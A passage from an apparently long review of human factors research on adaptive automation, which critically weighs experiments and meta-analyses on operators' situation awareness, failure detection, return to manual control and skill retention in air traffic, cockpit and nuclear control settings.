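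The researchers therefore changed the test for the main experiment. At each freeze, an experimenter picked the three most important aircraft, starting with any in conflict, and sketched their positions on a blank map. The participant then answered nine questions about each aircraft, three each on perception, comprehension and projection. Everyone completed ten trials, two with each kind of help and two by hand, and each trial had three freezes.

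This time, perception was significantly better when automation helped operators acquire information than in any other condition, including manual control (p = 0.005 for the overall effect). The total awareness score was also highest with this help, but it was significantly higher only than the score with help in carrying out actions. The kind of help had no significant effect on comprehension or projection.

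Contrary to the researchers' expectations, help with analysis or decisions did not reduce awareness. Manual control, which they had expected to support awareness, gave no advantage in perception. In trials with adaptive help, participants' comprehension of the situation was slightly better during manual periods than during automated ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.062).

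Part of the sweeping line's advantage may come from how the test worked. The line and the table provided much the same facts, but the line displayed them beside the aircraft, while the table listed them by call sign. The test identified aircraft by position, so someone who had learned the facts from the table would have had to match each call sign to a place on the map before answering. The line may still be the better display, since controllers have to make the same match at work, but the result does not show that automating information acquisition improves awareness in general.

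The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks from the p-values. Eight participants with 30 freezes each produced 240 sets of answers, and the reported test appears to treat these as separate observations after adjusting for overall differences between participants. It doesn't fully account for how one kind of display may suit some participants better than others. With only eight participants, two or three who liked the sweeping line could have made a large difference.

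Each freeze was also long. Perry and colleagues allowed about 20 minutes per trial for the questions, or nearly seven minutes per freeze, so the last answers depended on memories several minutes old. According to *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing*, a report on the same two experiments, the researchers hoped that the measure would eventually be used to trigger automation. A test that takes 20 minutes for every 30 minutes of work can't do this directly, and Perry and colleagues call for methods that work in real time.

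All the questions were about aircraft. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants knew, at any given moment, if the automation was on.

### Why self-ratings rise with automation

Forty-five participants in an experiment published in 2025 did four simulated cockpit tasks at once: monitoring lights and scales, answering radio calls, managing fuel pumps and tracking a target. Each person completed five six-minute scenarios in random order, one at each level of automation from fully manual to fully automated. The tracking automation was 50, 70 or 99 percent reliable, depending on the participant's group, and an on-screen indicator showed when it failed.

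Participants rated their own situation awareness after each scenario. The ratings rose significantly with the level of automation, the opposite of Jou's result. Tracking performance also improved with more automation and with greater reliability. Participants who had seen the automation fail repeatedly tended to say they would have preferred a lower level.

The researchers present these levels as a form of adaptive automation, but no trigger changed them in response to the participant or the task. The experiment is about the amount of automation, like the reactor shutdown. The two results can differ so much because of how the rating scale works. It combines three ratings:

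awareness = understanding + attentional supply − attentional demand

Attentional supply is how much attention the person had available, and attentional demand is how much the situation required. Because the formula subtracts demand, a person's score can rise without any gain in understanding. Suppose someone rates understanding and supply at 12 each in both the manual and the automated scenario, but rates demand at 18 in the manual scenario and 8 in the automated one. The awareness score rises from 6 to 16.

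Automation probably lowered the demand rating a lot, because each scenario contained 116 scripted events, about one every three seconds, and in the manual scenario the participant had to deal with all of them while tracking the target. The total score doesn't separate the increase due to lower demand from the increase due to better understanding.

### Does the measure explain the disagreement?

Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, identify three main ways of measuring awareness in aviation: questions during a freeze, questions while the task continues (live probes), and ratings afterwards. The experiments on changing or varied automation used all three:

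| Measure | Experiment | Comparison | Result for awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze queries | Kaber and Endsley | Levels and shares of automated time, on a schedule | Higher at intermediate levels; share of time had little effect |
| Freeze queries | Kaber and colleagues, pilot | Adaptive help at four stages | No significant difference |
| Freeze queries, cued | Kaber and colleagues, main experiment | Adaptive help at four stages, manual | Perception best with help in acquiring information |
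| Freeze queries | Vogl and colleagues (2025) | Voluntary and forced handovers | Comprehension better with voluntary handovers, perception worse |
| Live probes | Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) | Adaptive, static, manual | Both kinds of automation better than manual; no significant difference between them |
| Live probes | Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) | Adaptive, static, manual | Both kinds of automation better than manual when load rose; no difference when it fell |
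| Self-ratings | Calhoun and colleagues (2011) | Adaptive, static | Higher with adaptive |
| Self-ratings | Calhoun and colleagues (2012) | Adaptive, static | Higher with adaptive, but not significantly |
| Self-ratings | Cockpit tasks (2025) | Five fixed levels | Higher with more automation |
| Not specified in the review | De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) | Adaptive, static, manual | Higher with adaptive |
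| Not specified in the review | Jou and colleagues (2011) | Five amounts of automated time, on a schedule | Lower with more automation |

For Cosenzo, Calhoun, De Visser and Jou, the table follows the summaries by O'Hara and Higgins.

The comparison between adaptive and static automation matters most to a designer. Neither experiment with live probes found an advantage for adaptive automation, and none of the freeze-query experiments compared a triggered system with static automation. The reported advantages come from participants' ratings of their own awareness and from De Visser and Parasuraman's experiment, where the kind of measure is uncertain. The evidence that adaptive automation improves awareness more than static automation is therefore largely subjective. Participants' ratings are useful, but people may feel more aware simply because the work was easier.

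One experiment, by Bailey and colleagues, compared situation awareness under a trigger with awareness under yoked control, which is a better test of timing than any comparison in the table. But they found an advantage only in people prone to complacency, and the groups were very small.

Live probes may favour automation over manual work for a different reason. An operator with time to spare can look up the answer to a live probe, but has to remember the answer to a freeze query. Automation could easily improve operators' ability to look up information without improving their recall. Both abilities matter in practice, because a pilot may have a few seconds to check an altitude, but has to rely on memory when a collision is imminent.

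The type of measure can't explain everything, because the experiments also measured awareness of different things. In the drone study, the automation helped identify targets in the drone's video, and at least some of the questions were about the ground vehicle, which the participant still controlled. A gain there shows that participants used their freed attention for the rest of the mission. In the air traffic experiment, the questions were about the aircraft that the automation was helping to manage. Jou's students handed most or all of the shutdown over to the automation, which left little else to be aware of.

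This difference fits the two opposing arguments better than the choice between probes and freezes does. Operators seem to gain awareness of the work they keep and may lose awareness of the work they give up, unless the automation itself displays information, as the sweeping line does. The evidence is indirect, because no experiment in the table tested the same people separately on both kinds of work. The changed result in Kaber and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the details of a test matter, but the pilot used different people, and with eight people in each experiment the change could be due to chance.

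Better awareness also did not reliably lead to better performance. Kaber and Endsley's participants were most aware at levels of automation where they did not perform best. In the air traffic task, people given recommended decisions let significantly more conflicts develop than people given the table, even though their awareness was no worse. Perry and colleagues suggest that the people given recommendations waited for the computer's warning before acting. An operator can get by with this strategy while knowing little about the traffic, as long as the computer gives a warning.

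## Detecting automation failures and taking back control

When automation fails, the operator has to notice the failure and then do the task manually. An operator can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a pilot may see at once that the autopilot has disconnected but still fly badly by hand. Experimenters measure the first ability by the share of failures people detect, and the second by return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task after the automation fails or switches off. The time people take to correct a failure depends on both abilities.

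Adaptive automation could help operators detect failures or take back control, because it gives them some of the work some of the time. It could also make failures worse. Most adaptive systems add automation when the operator is busiest, so a failure is likely to come when the operator has little time to deal with it.

### What the operator loses as automation does more

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by result, treating conditions as tied if their results did not differ significantly.

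Kendall's τ measures how well two such rankings agree. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher score, and *D* the number in which it has the lower one. Leaving aside a correction for ties:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Suppose performance is best with a little automation, second best with a lot and worst with none. Two of the three pairs favour more automation and one favours less, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The averages across experiments were:

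| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Main task after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Secondary task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, but with worse performance after the automation failed and poorer situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

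The evidence on workload is weaker than the table suggests. The paper reports *t* = −1.284 for the 12 experiments, which gives a one-tailed p of about 0.11, not 0.056. Six experiments found lower workload with more automation, four found no relation, and two found higher workload.

The averages also don't measure the size of the harm. A τ of −1 could mean that operators took one second longer to recover or one minute longer. An experiment with two conditions can only produce a τ of −1, 0 or 1, so a single significant difference has a large effect on the average. Part of each correlation may also reflect the difference between some automation and none, because manual work counted as the lowest degree of automation.

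For the awareness result, Onnasch and colleagues used direct tests but also counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of poor awareness. An operator who accepts a bad recommendation may know the situation well but trust the computer more. This part of the result also overlaps with the failure result, so the two are not fully independent evidence of a drawback.

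### Where the cost becomes marked

Onnasch and colleagues separately analysed six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the degree of automation correlated 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. They concluded that the danger increases sharply when the automation starts to choose actions for the operator. They attributed this to people remembering a situation better when they have had to choose an action themselves, which leaves them better prepared to take over.

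They therefore recommend that operators stay partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failure would be serious. They found no degree of automation below which adding more was free of risk, so they reject the simpler advice that a medium degree is best.

The boundary is plausible, but the −0.90 figure rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments in the paper's table have a result for the main task after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The other four may show that action support improves routine performance, but they don't show how operators perform when they have to take the task back.

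The boundary suggests that an adaptive system could return only part of a function to the operator. It could continue to analyse the traffic and let the controller decide what to do, instead of switching from full automation to manual control. The meta-analysis compared degrees of automation but did not test such a switch, and operators who have just moved to a lower degree may not perform like those who have worked at it all along.

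### Nuclear crews who did not show the trade-off

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. The trade-off did not seem to depend on expertise, but three experiments are too few to establish that. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

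Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. They had already argued, in an earlier exchange with David Kaber, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. On this view, adding more student experiments to the meta-analysis would not help much.

Four researchers, three of them authors of the meta-analysis, replied. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation, made five criticisms:

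- The automation did not fail. It guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that did not close.
- The awareness measure asked which plant parameters were important, not what their current values were.
- Operators' own ratings did indicate more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
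- The experiment had eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to reveal a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first criticism is the most damaging. The lumberjack effect concerns what a crew would do if the procedure system itself gave a wrong instruction or went blank, whereas a crew whose procedure system is working properly may well find a stuck valve faster with its help. The experiment is still relevant to control rooms because it tested whether crews overlook faulty equipment when a computer runs the procedure, and it found no sign that they do.

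The fourth criticism limits even that result, because a comparison based on eight crews has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, roughly 1.2 times its standard deviation between crews. Small samples can't explain the rise in awareness, which the experiment did detect. But the second criticism applies to that rise, because an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

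In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real workplaces is an open question. To settle it, researchers would need to give experienced crews a system that sometimes makes mistakes and measure the crews' performance before and after each one.

### A twelve-second delay in air traffic control

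In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) made the automation itself fail and tested a much larger sample. They randomly assigned 204 students to two groups of 102. After training and half an hour of manual practice, each student controlled simulated air traffic for three 30-minute periods.

The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed off departing aircraft, and prevented conflicts. A conflict was a pair of aircraft that would come within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. With the lower degree of automation, the computer highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged which pairs would conflict. With the higher degree, the computer resolved conflicts itself by having one aircraft climb 1,000 feet.

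In both groups, the automation missed the same six of the 30 conflicts and gave no warning. The students therefore had to find these six unaided and resolve them by hand.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts (p < 0.01), a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the required separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in the proportion of missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14).

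This result, from a large experiment that compared automation on either side of the boundary between analysis and action, supports one part of the trade-off. The other parts are less clear because workload was not significantly lower with the higher degree of automation (p = 0.08), and the researchers did not measure situation awareness or routine conflict detection. Students with the lower degree raised more false alarms about pairs that would have passed safely, which is a drawback of leaving the decision to a human.

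The automation missed one conflict in five, so students had good reason to watch it. An operator whose automation fails once a year might take much longer to react. The students also knew how to resolve conflicts by hand because they had practised earlier the same day.

### Can a system tell when an operator will miss a failure?

Griffiths and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether operators' reports of their own state could predict how they would handle a failure. If so, an adaptive system could reduce the automation or otherwise change the work before the operator became vulnerable. The simulation paused every three minutes, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. For each measure, the researchers averaged the last two ratings before each failure and compared the result with that student's average over the whole experiment.

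A one-point rise in workload above a student's own average reduced the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75. A student who would otherwise resolve 70 percent of them would then resolve about 57 percent. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.40. A one-point rise in trust increased them by a factor of 1.36, perhaps because students trusted the automation more once they had learned when it was likely to fail. Engagement had no effect when the researchers analysed the groups together.

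In the combined analysis, none of the four ratings predicted how fast students responded. This is a problem for designers because the two degrees of automation differed in response speed. The effects on accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, so the results give no reason to use different triggers for different degrees of automation.

Some of the predictors may be too unstable to use. In a 2022 study with the same higher degree of automation, Griffiths and colleagues found that students responded more slowly after their trust increased, and that workload had no effect. The 2025 experiment repeated that condition with the same number of students and did not reproduce the findings on trust or fatigue. Reducing automation whenever trust rose would have seemed sensible after the 2022 study, but the later results suggest it would not help.

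The workload result is a problem for the usual form of adaptive automation, because a system that starts resolving conflicts when workload is high does so just when operators are more likely to miss its failures. This might still be worthwhile if it reduced their workload enough, but in this experiment the group with the higher degree of automation was slower to correct failures and did not have a significantly lower workload. The system could instead accept aircraft and hand them on, which would free some of the controller's attention and leave conflicts for the controller to resolve.

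That suggestion assumes that high workload causes missed conflicts. The study can't show this, because harder traffic may have raised the students' workload and separately made conflicts harder to spot. The study also didn't adjust the automation in response to the workload ratings. An experiment that did would show whether this helps.

### Ten minutes of manual control

If operators monitor poorly because the machine always does the task, giving the task back to them for a while might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Their participants worked on a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while watching for failures of an automated system that looked after the engine gauges.

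The researchers compared three arrangements:

- Scheduled return: everyone in the group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. The researchers call this model-based allocation.
- Performance-based return: participants took over the gauges for the same ten minutes, but only if they had not met a set standard for detecting failures up to then.
- No return: the gauges stayed automated throughout.

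All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes of automation. When the gauges became automatic again after the manual period, both groups that had returned to manual control detected significantly more failures than before. The three sessions totaled 90 minutes, which left about 40 minutes after the manual period. The experiment therefore supports a benefit within that time, but can't show whether it would have lasted for several hours.

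This experiment provides some of the most direct evidence for the original case for adaptive automation. The system gave people more work, and the benefit appeared after they had handed it back. The experiment also tested whether people noticed failures, which Di Flumeri and colleagues' study of idle controllers did not.

Only the performance-based return to manual control was strictly adaptive. Both methods improved monitoring, so the benefit does not seem to depend on measuring each operator's performance. The two groups may also have been treated very similarly, because if nearly everyone monitored badly at first, nearly everyone in the performance-based group would have missed the standard and taken over the gauges.

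Everyone in the scheduled group took over the gauges regardless of their score, so the tendency of unusually low scores to rise next time can't explain that group's improvement.

### Why monitoring might have improved

One explanation is that people who have just practiced operating the gauges by hand have a fresh memory of what a fault looks like and what to do about it. Another is that participants had to keep looking at the gauges for ten minutes and may have kept the habit when the automation returned. Both would support the argument that occasional manual work keeps operators in the loop.

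Other explanations are less favorable to adaptive automation. Participants may have inferred from getting the gauges back that the experimenters considered the gauges important, and so given them more attention and the other tasks less. In that case, a message saying "watch the engine gauges" might have worked as well. The change may also have broken the monotony of the session, in which case a short rest or a different extra task could have had the same effect. Or participants may have learned during the manual period how often faults occurred, and trusted the automation less afterwards.

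The position of the gauges could matter too. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) point out in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* that earlier studies of poor monitoring had always put the automated task at the edge of the display, away from the manual tasks. Position alone can't explain an improvement if the gauges didn't move, but ten minutes of manual control might have taught people to look at a part of the screen they had been neglecting. A better layout might make that practice unnecessary.

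Four extra groups would help to separate these explanations. One would get a reminder, one a rest, one an unrelated manual task, and one practice with the gauges before the first session. If only the group that took over the gauges midway improved, the case for renewed involvement would be much stronger.

### When a manual period is worth its cost

While operators work by hand, they lose the help of a machine that is usually right. Suppose they control the gauges for a share *m* of the time and then catch a proportion *h* of engine faults. For the rest of the time, the automation catches a proportion *a*, and the operator catches some of those it misses. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the proportion of the automation's misses that the operator catches without manual periods, and *q*<sub>1</sub> the proportion with them. Manual periods reduce the total number of missed faults if:

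*m*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) < (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

In this invented example, the automation catches 90 percent of faults, and periods of manual control raise the operator's detection of the rest from 30 to 50 percent. Operators alternate 10 minutes of manual control with 40 minutes of automation, so the fraction of time under manual control, *m*, is 0.2. Permanent automation leaves 7 percent of faults undetected. If operators catch 70 percent of faults during manual control, the cycle leaves 10 percent undetected, which is worse than permanent automation despite the much better monitoring. Operators would have to catch more than 85 percent during manual control for the cycle to leave fewer faults undetected than permanent automation.

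The calculation treats every fault as equally serious, but the harm from a missed fault depends partly on when it happens. A system could return the gauges to the pilot during a quiet part of the flight, such as cruise, when a missed fault does little damage and the pilot has time to deal with it. This manual period might be of little use, though, if the improvement in monitoring wore off before the descent, when monitoring matters more.

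In their 2020 review, O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation helped operators recognise failures and recover from them, although they describe the research as limited. The 1996 experiment supports the claim about recognition. Its main result concerns whether people noticed failures, so it is much weaker evidence that they would then control a difficult process well by hand.

### Keeping a skill for months

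Monitoring can deteriorate and improve within an hour and a half, as it did in the 1996 experiment. But a pilot who rarely flies by hand may lose manual skill over months, and an experiment with three half-hour sessions can't show whether ten minutes of practice would prevent that. Neither can Griffiths and colleagues' study, because its students had learned the manual task that same day.

A test of skill retention would first train operators to the same standard. The operators would then work for several months with manual control, static automation or adaptive automation. At intervals, the researchers would turn off the automation without notice. They would also record how many hours each person worked by hand, to test whether adaptive switching preserves skill better than the same amount of ordinary practice.

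The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. An adaptive system that takes over whenever traffic is heavy gives the controller manual practice only when traffic is light. After a year, that controller may have hundreds of hours of recent manual experience, none of it with heavy traffic. If the automation then fails at a peak, the controller has to handle heavy traffic by hand without recent practice. A retention test that used only light traffic would miss this loss of skill. A training programme could try to prevent it by having controllers handle heavy traffic by hand in a simulator.

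## Whether the switching itself helps, and how far the results carry

When operators do better with adaptive automation, the reason may be the help itself, the alternation between manual and automated work, or the timing of the help. Static automation already provides the help, and a simple timer could provide the alternation, so measuring the operator or the task is worthwhile only if well-timed help adds a further benefit.

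### What each experiment compared

The table sorts 29 experiments in which a trigger switched the automation in at least one condition. Each experiment appears once, in the row for the comparison that is most informative about timing.

| Compared with | Experiments | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Kaber and colleagues (2002, 2006), Itoh and Inagaki (2014), Aricò and colleagues (2016), Cabrall and colleagues (2018), Heard and colleagues (2020) | Better performance or awareness on at least one measure |
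| Static or other non-adaptive automation | Parasuraman and colleagues (2009), Cosenzo and colleagues (2010), Ting and colleagues (2010), Calhoun and colleagues (2011, 2012), Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012) | Better performance on at least one task |
| Static automation | Hilburn and colleagues (1997), Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019) | Smaller rise in workload in the first, higher vigilance score in the second |
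| Static automation | De Visser and Parasuraman (2011), Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011), Taylor and colleagues (2013) | No gain in performance, or gains offset by losses |
| Changes ordered by the operator | Bailey and colleagues (2006, second experiment), Kidwell and colleagues (2012), Sauer and colleagues (2012), Li and colleagues (2013) | Lower workload in the first, worse performance in the second, no clear difference in performance in the third; in the fourth, a mixture of both did best |
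| Another triggering or handover rule | Freeman (1995), Miller (2013), Montgomery, Vogl and colleagues (2025) | Some rules did better than others on some measures |
| The same help at random times | Wilson and Russell (2007) | Better performance |
| Help on another person's schedule | Prinzel and colleagues (2003), Bailey and colleagues (2006, first experiment) | Better tracking and lower workload in the first, no difference in performance in the second |
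| Help on a fixed schedule | Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) | Better detection of failures under both arrangements |

Comparisons with static automation form the largest group, and they favour adaptive automation more often than not. But they can't show whether the benefit comes from good timing or from the switching itself. Only the four experiments in the last three rows compare triggered help with help given regardless of the operator's state.

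### Four tests of timing

In Wilson and Russell's drone experiment, performance improved less when the help came at random times. O'Hara and Higgins discount this study because they treat it as only a comparison with unaided work. By their description, the help slowed the targets, giving the operator more time to evaluate them, and showed messages about the vehicles' health in a drop-down tab instead of on a separate display.

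The operator therefore kept every task and never had to work out which tasks were automated. The experiment is good evidence that making a task easier at the right moment helps, but weaker evidence for taking a function away from the operator and handing it back, because that switch is more disruptive.

Both yoked experiments switched a tracking task according to a brain signal, but only the one from 2003 found that people performed better when their own signal triggered the help. Bailey's result, from the other experiment, doesn't rule out a benefit. With 20 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 would take about 130 people in each group, far more than experiments of this kind usually have.

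The 1996 experiment on monitoring engine gauges could test very little about timing, because the manual period came at the same point for everybody.

The evidence that good timing helps therefore comes mainly from two experiments, both with physiological triggers. None of the 29 tested task load as a trigger in a similar way, although such a test would be fairly easy to arrange. Researchers could record when heavy traffic turned on the automation for one controller, then replay that schedule to another controller whose traffic peaked at different times.

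### Two reviews without a common measure

O'Hara and Higgins concluded in 2020 that adaptive automation generally improved task performance. They found exceptions they couldn't firmly explain, though they suspected the automation's help often didn't match the demands of the task. Adaptive automation had mixed effects on situation awareness and workload.

They also write that workload is likely to be lower with adaptive automation than with manual work, but higher than with static automation. The experiments they describe give little support to the second claim, although it is plausible because an operator who sometimes has to work by hand has more to do. Participants generally rated their workload with adaptive automation as lower than with static automation, or about the same. The main evidence for higher workload is the heart data from Taylor's driving aid, but the amount of help the aid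 gave may explain those data.

The review describes experiments one by one and does not estimate the size of the benefit. But it openly discusses their weaknesses, and states that comparing adaptive automation only with manual work can't show whether the adaptation helped.

Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed research relevant to safety-critical systems. They searched five databases for work published since 2013 and found 7,591 records after removing duplicates. Of these, 44 mentioned adaptive automation, and 14 of those contained empirical findings. Six of the 14 concerned cars, five aerospace and one shipping, and two did not specify a sector.

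They grouped the findings by theme and found no consistent evidence across contexts that adaptive or adaptable automation is effective. They still think adaptive automation can outperform other arrangements in the right setting. A 2017 experiment by Chen and colleagues on tracking vessels from a simulated submarine was among the less encouraging results, as neither arrangement maximised performance while preserving situation awareness.

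The review's comparison of adaptive with adaptable automation is unreliable. It reports that performance tends to be better when the machine controls the switching, whereas awareness and trust are higher when the operator does. It cites the 2013 experiment by Sauer, Nickel and Wastell for much of this, but that experiment had no adaptive group, so its results can't support the comparison. Sauer's 2012 experiment included both arrangements and found no clear difference in performance. Saghafian and colleagues also cite Calhoun's opposite conclusion, that direct comparisons favour adaptable automation on both performance and perceived workload.

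Fourteen articles is a generous count, because some were mainly about other subjects, such as how trust changes from moment to moment. But the researchers acknowledge that their search may have missed relevant experiments that used another name for adaptive automation. They also point out that most research takes place under normal conditions rather than during system breakdowns, a serious gap for safety-critical work.

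### Thirty-five studies and four averages

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, tried to measure the benefit with a meta-analysis of 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. The measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation:

*g* = *J*(*M*<sub>A</sub> − *M*<sub>C</sub>) / *s*

Here *M*<sub>A</sub> is the average score with adaptive automation, *M*<sub>C</sub> the average in the comparison condition and *s* their pooled standard deviation. *J* is slightly less than 1 and corrects for small samples. Johnson set the signs so that positive values always mean improvement:

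| Outcome | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | about 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | about 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | about 0.40 | not given |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64 percent of people without it. That would be a useful gain. The safety figure needs more caution because it covers situation awareness scores and responses to simulated failures; accident rates were seldom available.

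The larger problem is that Johnson averaged together studies that compared adaptive automation with manual work and studies that compared it with static automation. Suppose half the comparisons were with manual work and averaged *g* = 0.60, while the other half were with static automation and averaged 0.10. The overall average would be 0.35, but a designer who already had static automation could expect a gain of only about 0.10 from making it adaptive.

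The averages also mix machine-initiated with operator-initiated switching. Johnson recorded which kind each study used but gives no separate figures. Some of the evidence involves no trigger. For example, Johnson credits "adaptive intervals" with better gauge monitoring in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, but the automation there followed a fixed schedule.

Other researchers can't check the calculations because the paper doesn't give effect sizes for individual studies or say how many studies contributed to each average. It doesn't list the 35 studies, and its reference list has only 22 entries, several of them theoretical works. Two studies from 2018 and 2020 that it cites as evidence of lower workload are missing from that list. The three confidence intervals also have exactly the same width, which is unlikely even with rounded figures, because different outcomes usually come from different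 numbers of studies with different amounts of variation.

### How much the studies may disagree

An average effect can hide a mixture of systems that help and systems that harm. Meta-analyses therefore usually report heterogeneity, which is how much results vary between studies beyond what chance would produce. In the method section, Johnson commits to reporting two standard measures of it, Cochran's *Q* and *I*², but the results include neither.

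The confidence interval for performance allows a rough estimate. If *k* equally precise studies contributed to the average, its standard error would be given by:

SE² = (τ² + *v*) / *k*

In this equation, *v* is the variance that chance adds to each study's result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. An interval of 0.25 either side of the average implies a standard error of about 0.13. For a study with two groups of 20 people, *v* is about 0.1.

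If all 35 studies measured performance, τ would be about 0.7. Assuming the true effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.35, adaptive automation would then make performance worse in about 30 percent of cases. If only 12 studies measured performance, τ would be about 0.3 and the share of cases made worse would be about 13 percent. These estimates depend on an interval that may be unreliable, but they show why an average of 0.35 gives little assurance that a particular system will help.

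### A ranking of triggers without numbers

Johnson concludes that triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, followed by event triggers, and that performance triggers produced the smallest and least consistent gains. Johnson reports that the choice of trigger had a significant effect, but gives no averages, study counts or test results for the three groups. In the conclusion, Johnson calls for open study-level data to make such analyses possible.

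The ranking agrees with Sauer's finding that a performance trigger made people more tired and anxious. Operators also plausibly dislike help that arrives as a correction after a mistake. But the comparison conditions may explain part of the ranking. Calhoun compared performance triggers with static automation, whereas Aricò compared a brain-signal trigger only with an ordinary display. If the 35 studies show a similar pattern, state triggers would look better simply because they were compared with something easier to improve on.

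Johnson found no study of long-term retention of manual skill. Two studies had people do the task by hand after using automation. One found no difference between adaptive and static help, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. Johnson nevertheless concludes that well-designed adaptive automation can safeguard skills, which these results don't support.

### From students at a desktop to crews at work

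Even a reliable average would come mostly from simplified tasks. O'Hara and Higgins compare the typical experiment with a nuclear control room and find that they differ in almost every respect. The simulated systems are simple, so the tasks and displays are too. Most participants are students with limited training, while a control room has a crew of highly trained operators who can call on maintenance and engineering staff.

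The main exceptions in the table are the controllers in Hilburn's and Di Flumeri's experiments and the Army aviators in Vogl's. Vogl's experiment had no manual or static condition. The other two compared adaptive with static automation, but their clearest results concern workload and vigilance rather than performance.

Training could make the benefits of adaptive automation either smaller or larger. Professionals are less easily overloaded than beginners, so they have less to gain from help at busy moments. They also have their own ways of handling busy periods, such as putting off routine work, and automation that takes over a task could interfere with these. But people who use a system every day have time to learn when it will switch, which should make each switch less disruptive.

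Short experiments also miss slow changes. A participant may see a dozen switches in an afternoon, whereas an operator whose system switches six times an hour would see about 10,500 in a year of 220 eight-hour shifts. If one in a hundred were a mistake, the operator would see about two mistaken switches a week. Participants might overlook one such mistake in an experiment, but operators who met them regularly might stop trusting the system or turn it off.

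When one member of a crew is overloaded and another is idle, giving the work to the idle colleague may be better than automating it, but experiments on individuals can't test this. A trigger that measures only the overloaded operator would not detect that a colleague was free. Everyone in the crew would also need to know about a switch, including those whose own work had not changed.

O'Hara and Higgins consider simple experiments useful for finding problems and promising ideas early in a design, but they recommend that researchers later confirm the findings with professionals in real settings. The dispute over Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear crews shows why this is difficult. The study used a realistic simulator and licensed operators, but these did not make up for the lack of an automation failure.

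### What designers of real systems have chosen

The control system in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor lets the operators choose the level of automation. At the semi-automated level, it monitors the plant and advises on each step but takes no control actions. At the automatic level, it also carries out the actions. Whatever the level, it can't change safety-related systems, so it prompts the operator to make those changes by hand.

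The French utility Électricité de France took a similar approach in FITNESS, a prototype run on a plant simulator. Operators chose during the task how many steps of a procedure to automate. The designers wanted operators to manage the goals and leave work to the machine when a human added no clear value. O'Hara and Higgins found no published experiment that tested the design.

NuScale's engineers had a stronger reason to automate. When O'Hara and Higgins visited the company in 2016, it planned to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, with at least six licensed operators. When an alarm required a response, the automation would select the correct reactor, because an operator in charge of several identical units might otherwise act on the wrong one. The company had not finished the design at the time.

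The NuScale and General Electric designs both respond to events as well as to operators' commands. NuScale's planned alarm system silences itself after a reactor trip, and General Electric's system returns to manual operation. O'Hara and Higgins describe the industry's adaptive systems as entirely operator-commanded, but this is true only of the main decisions about control.

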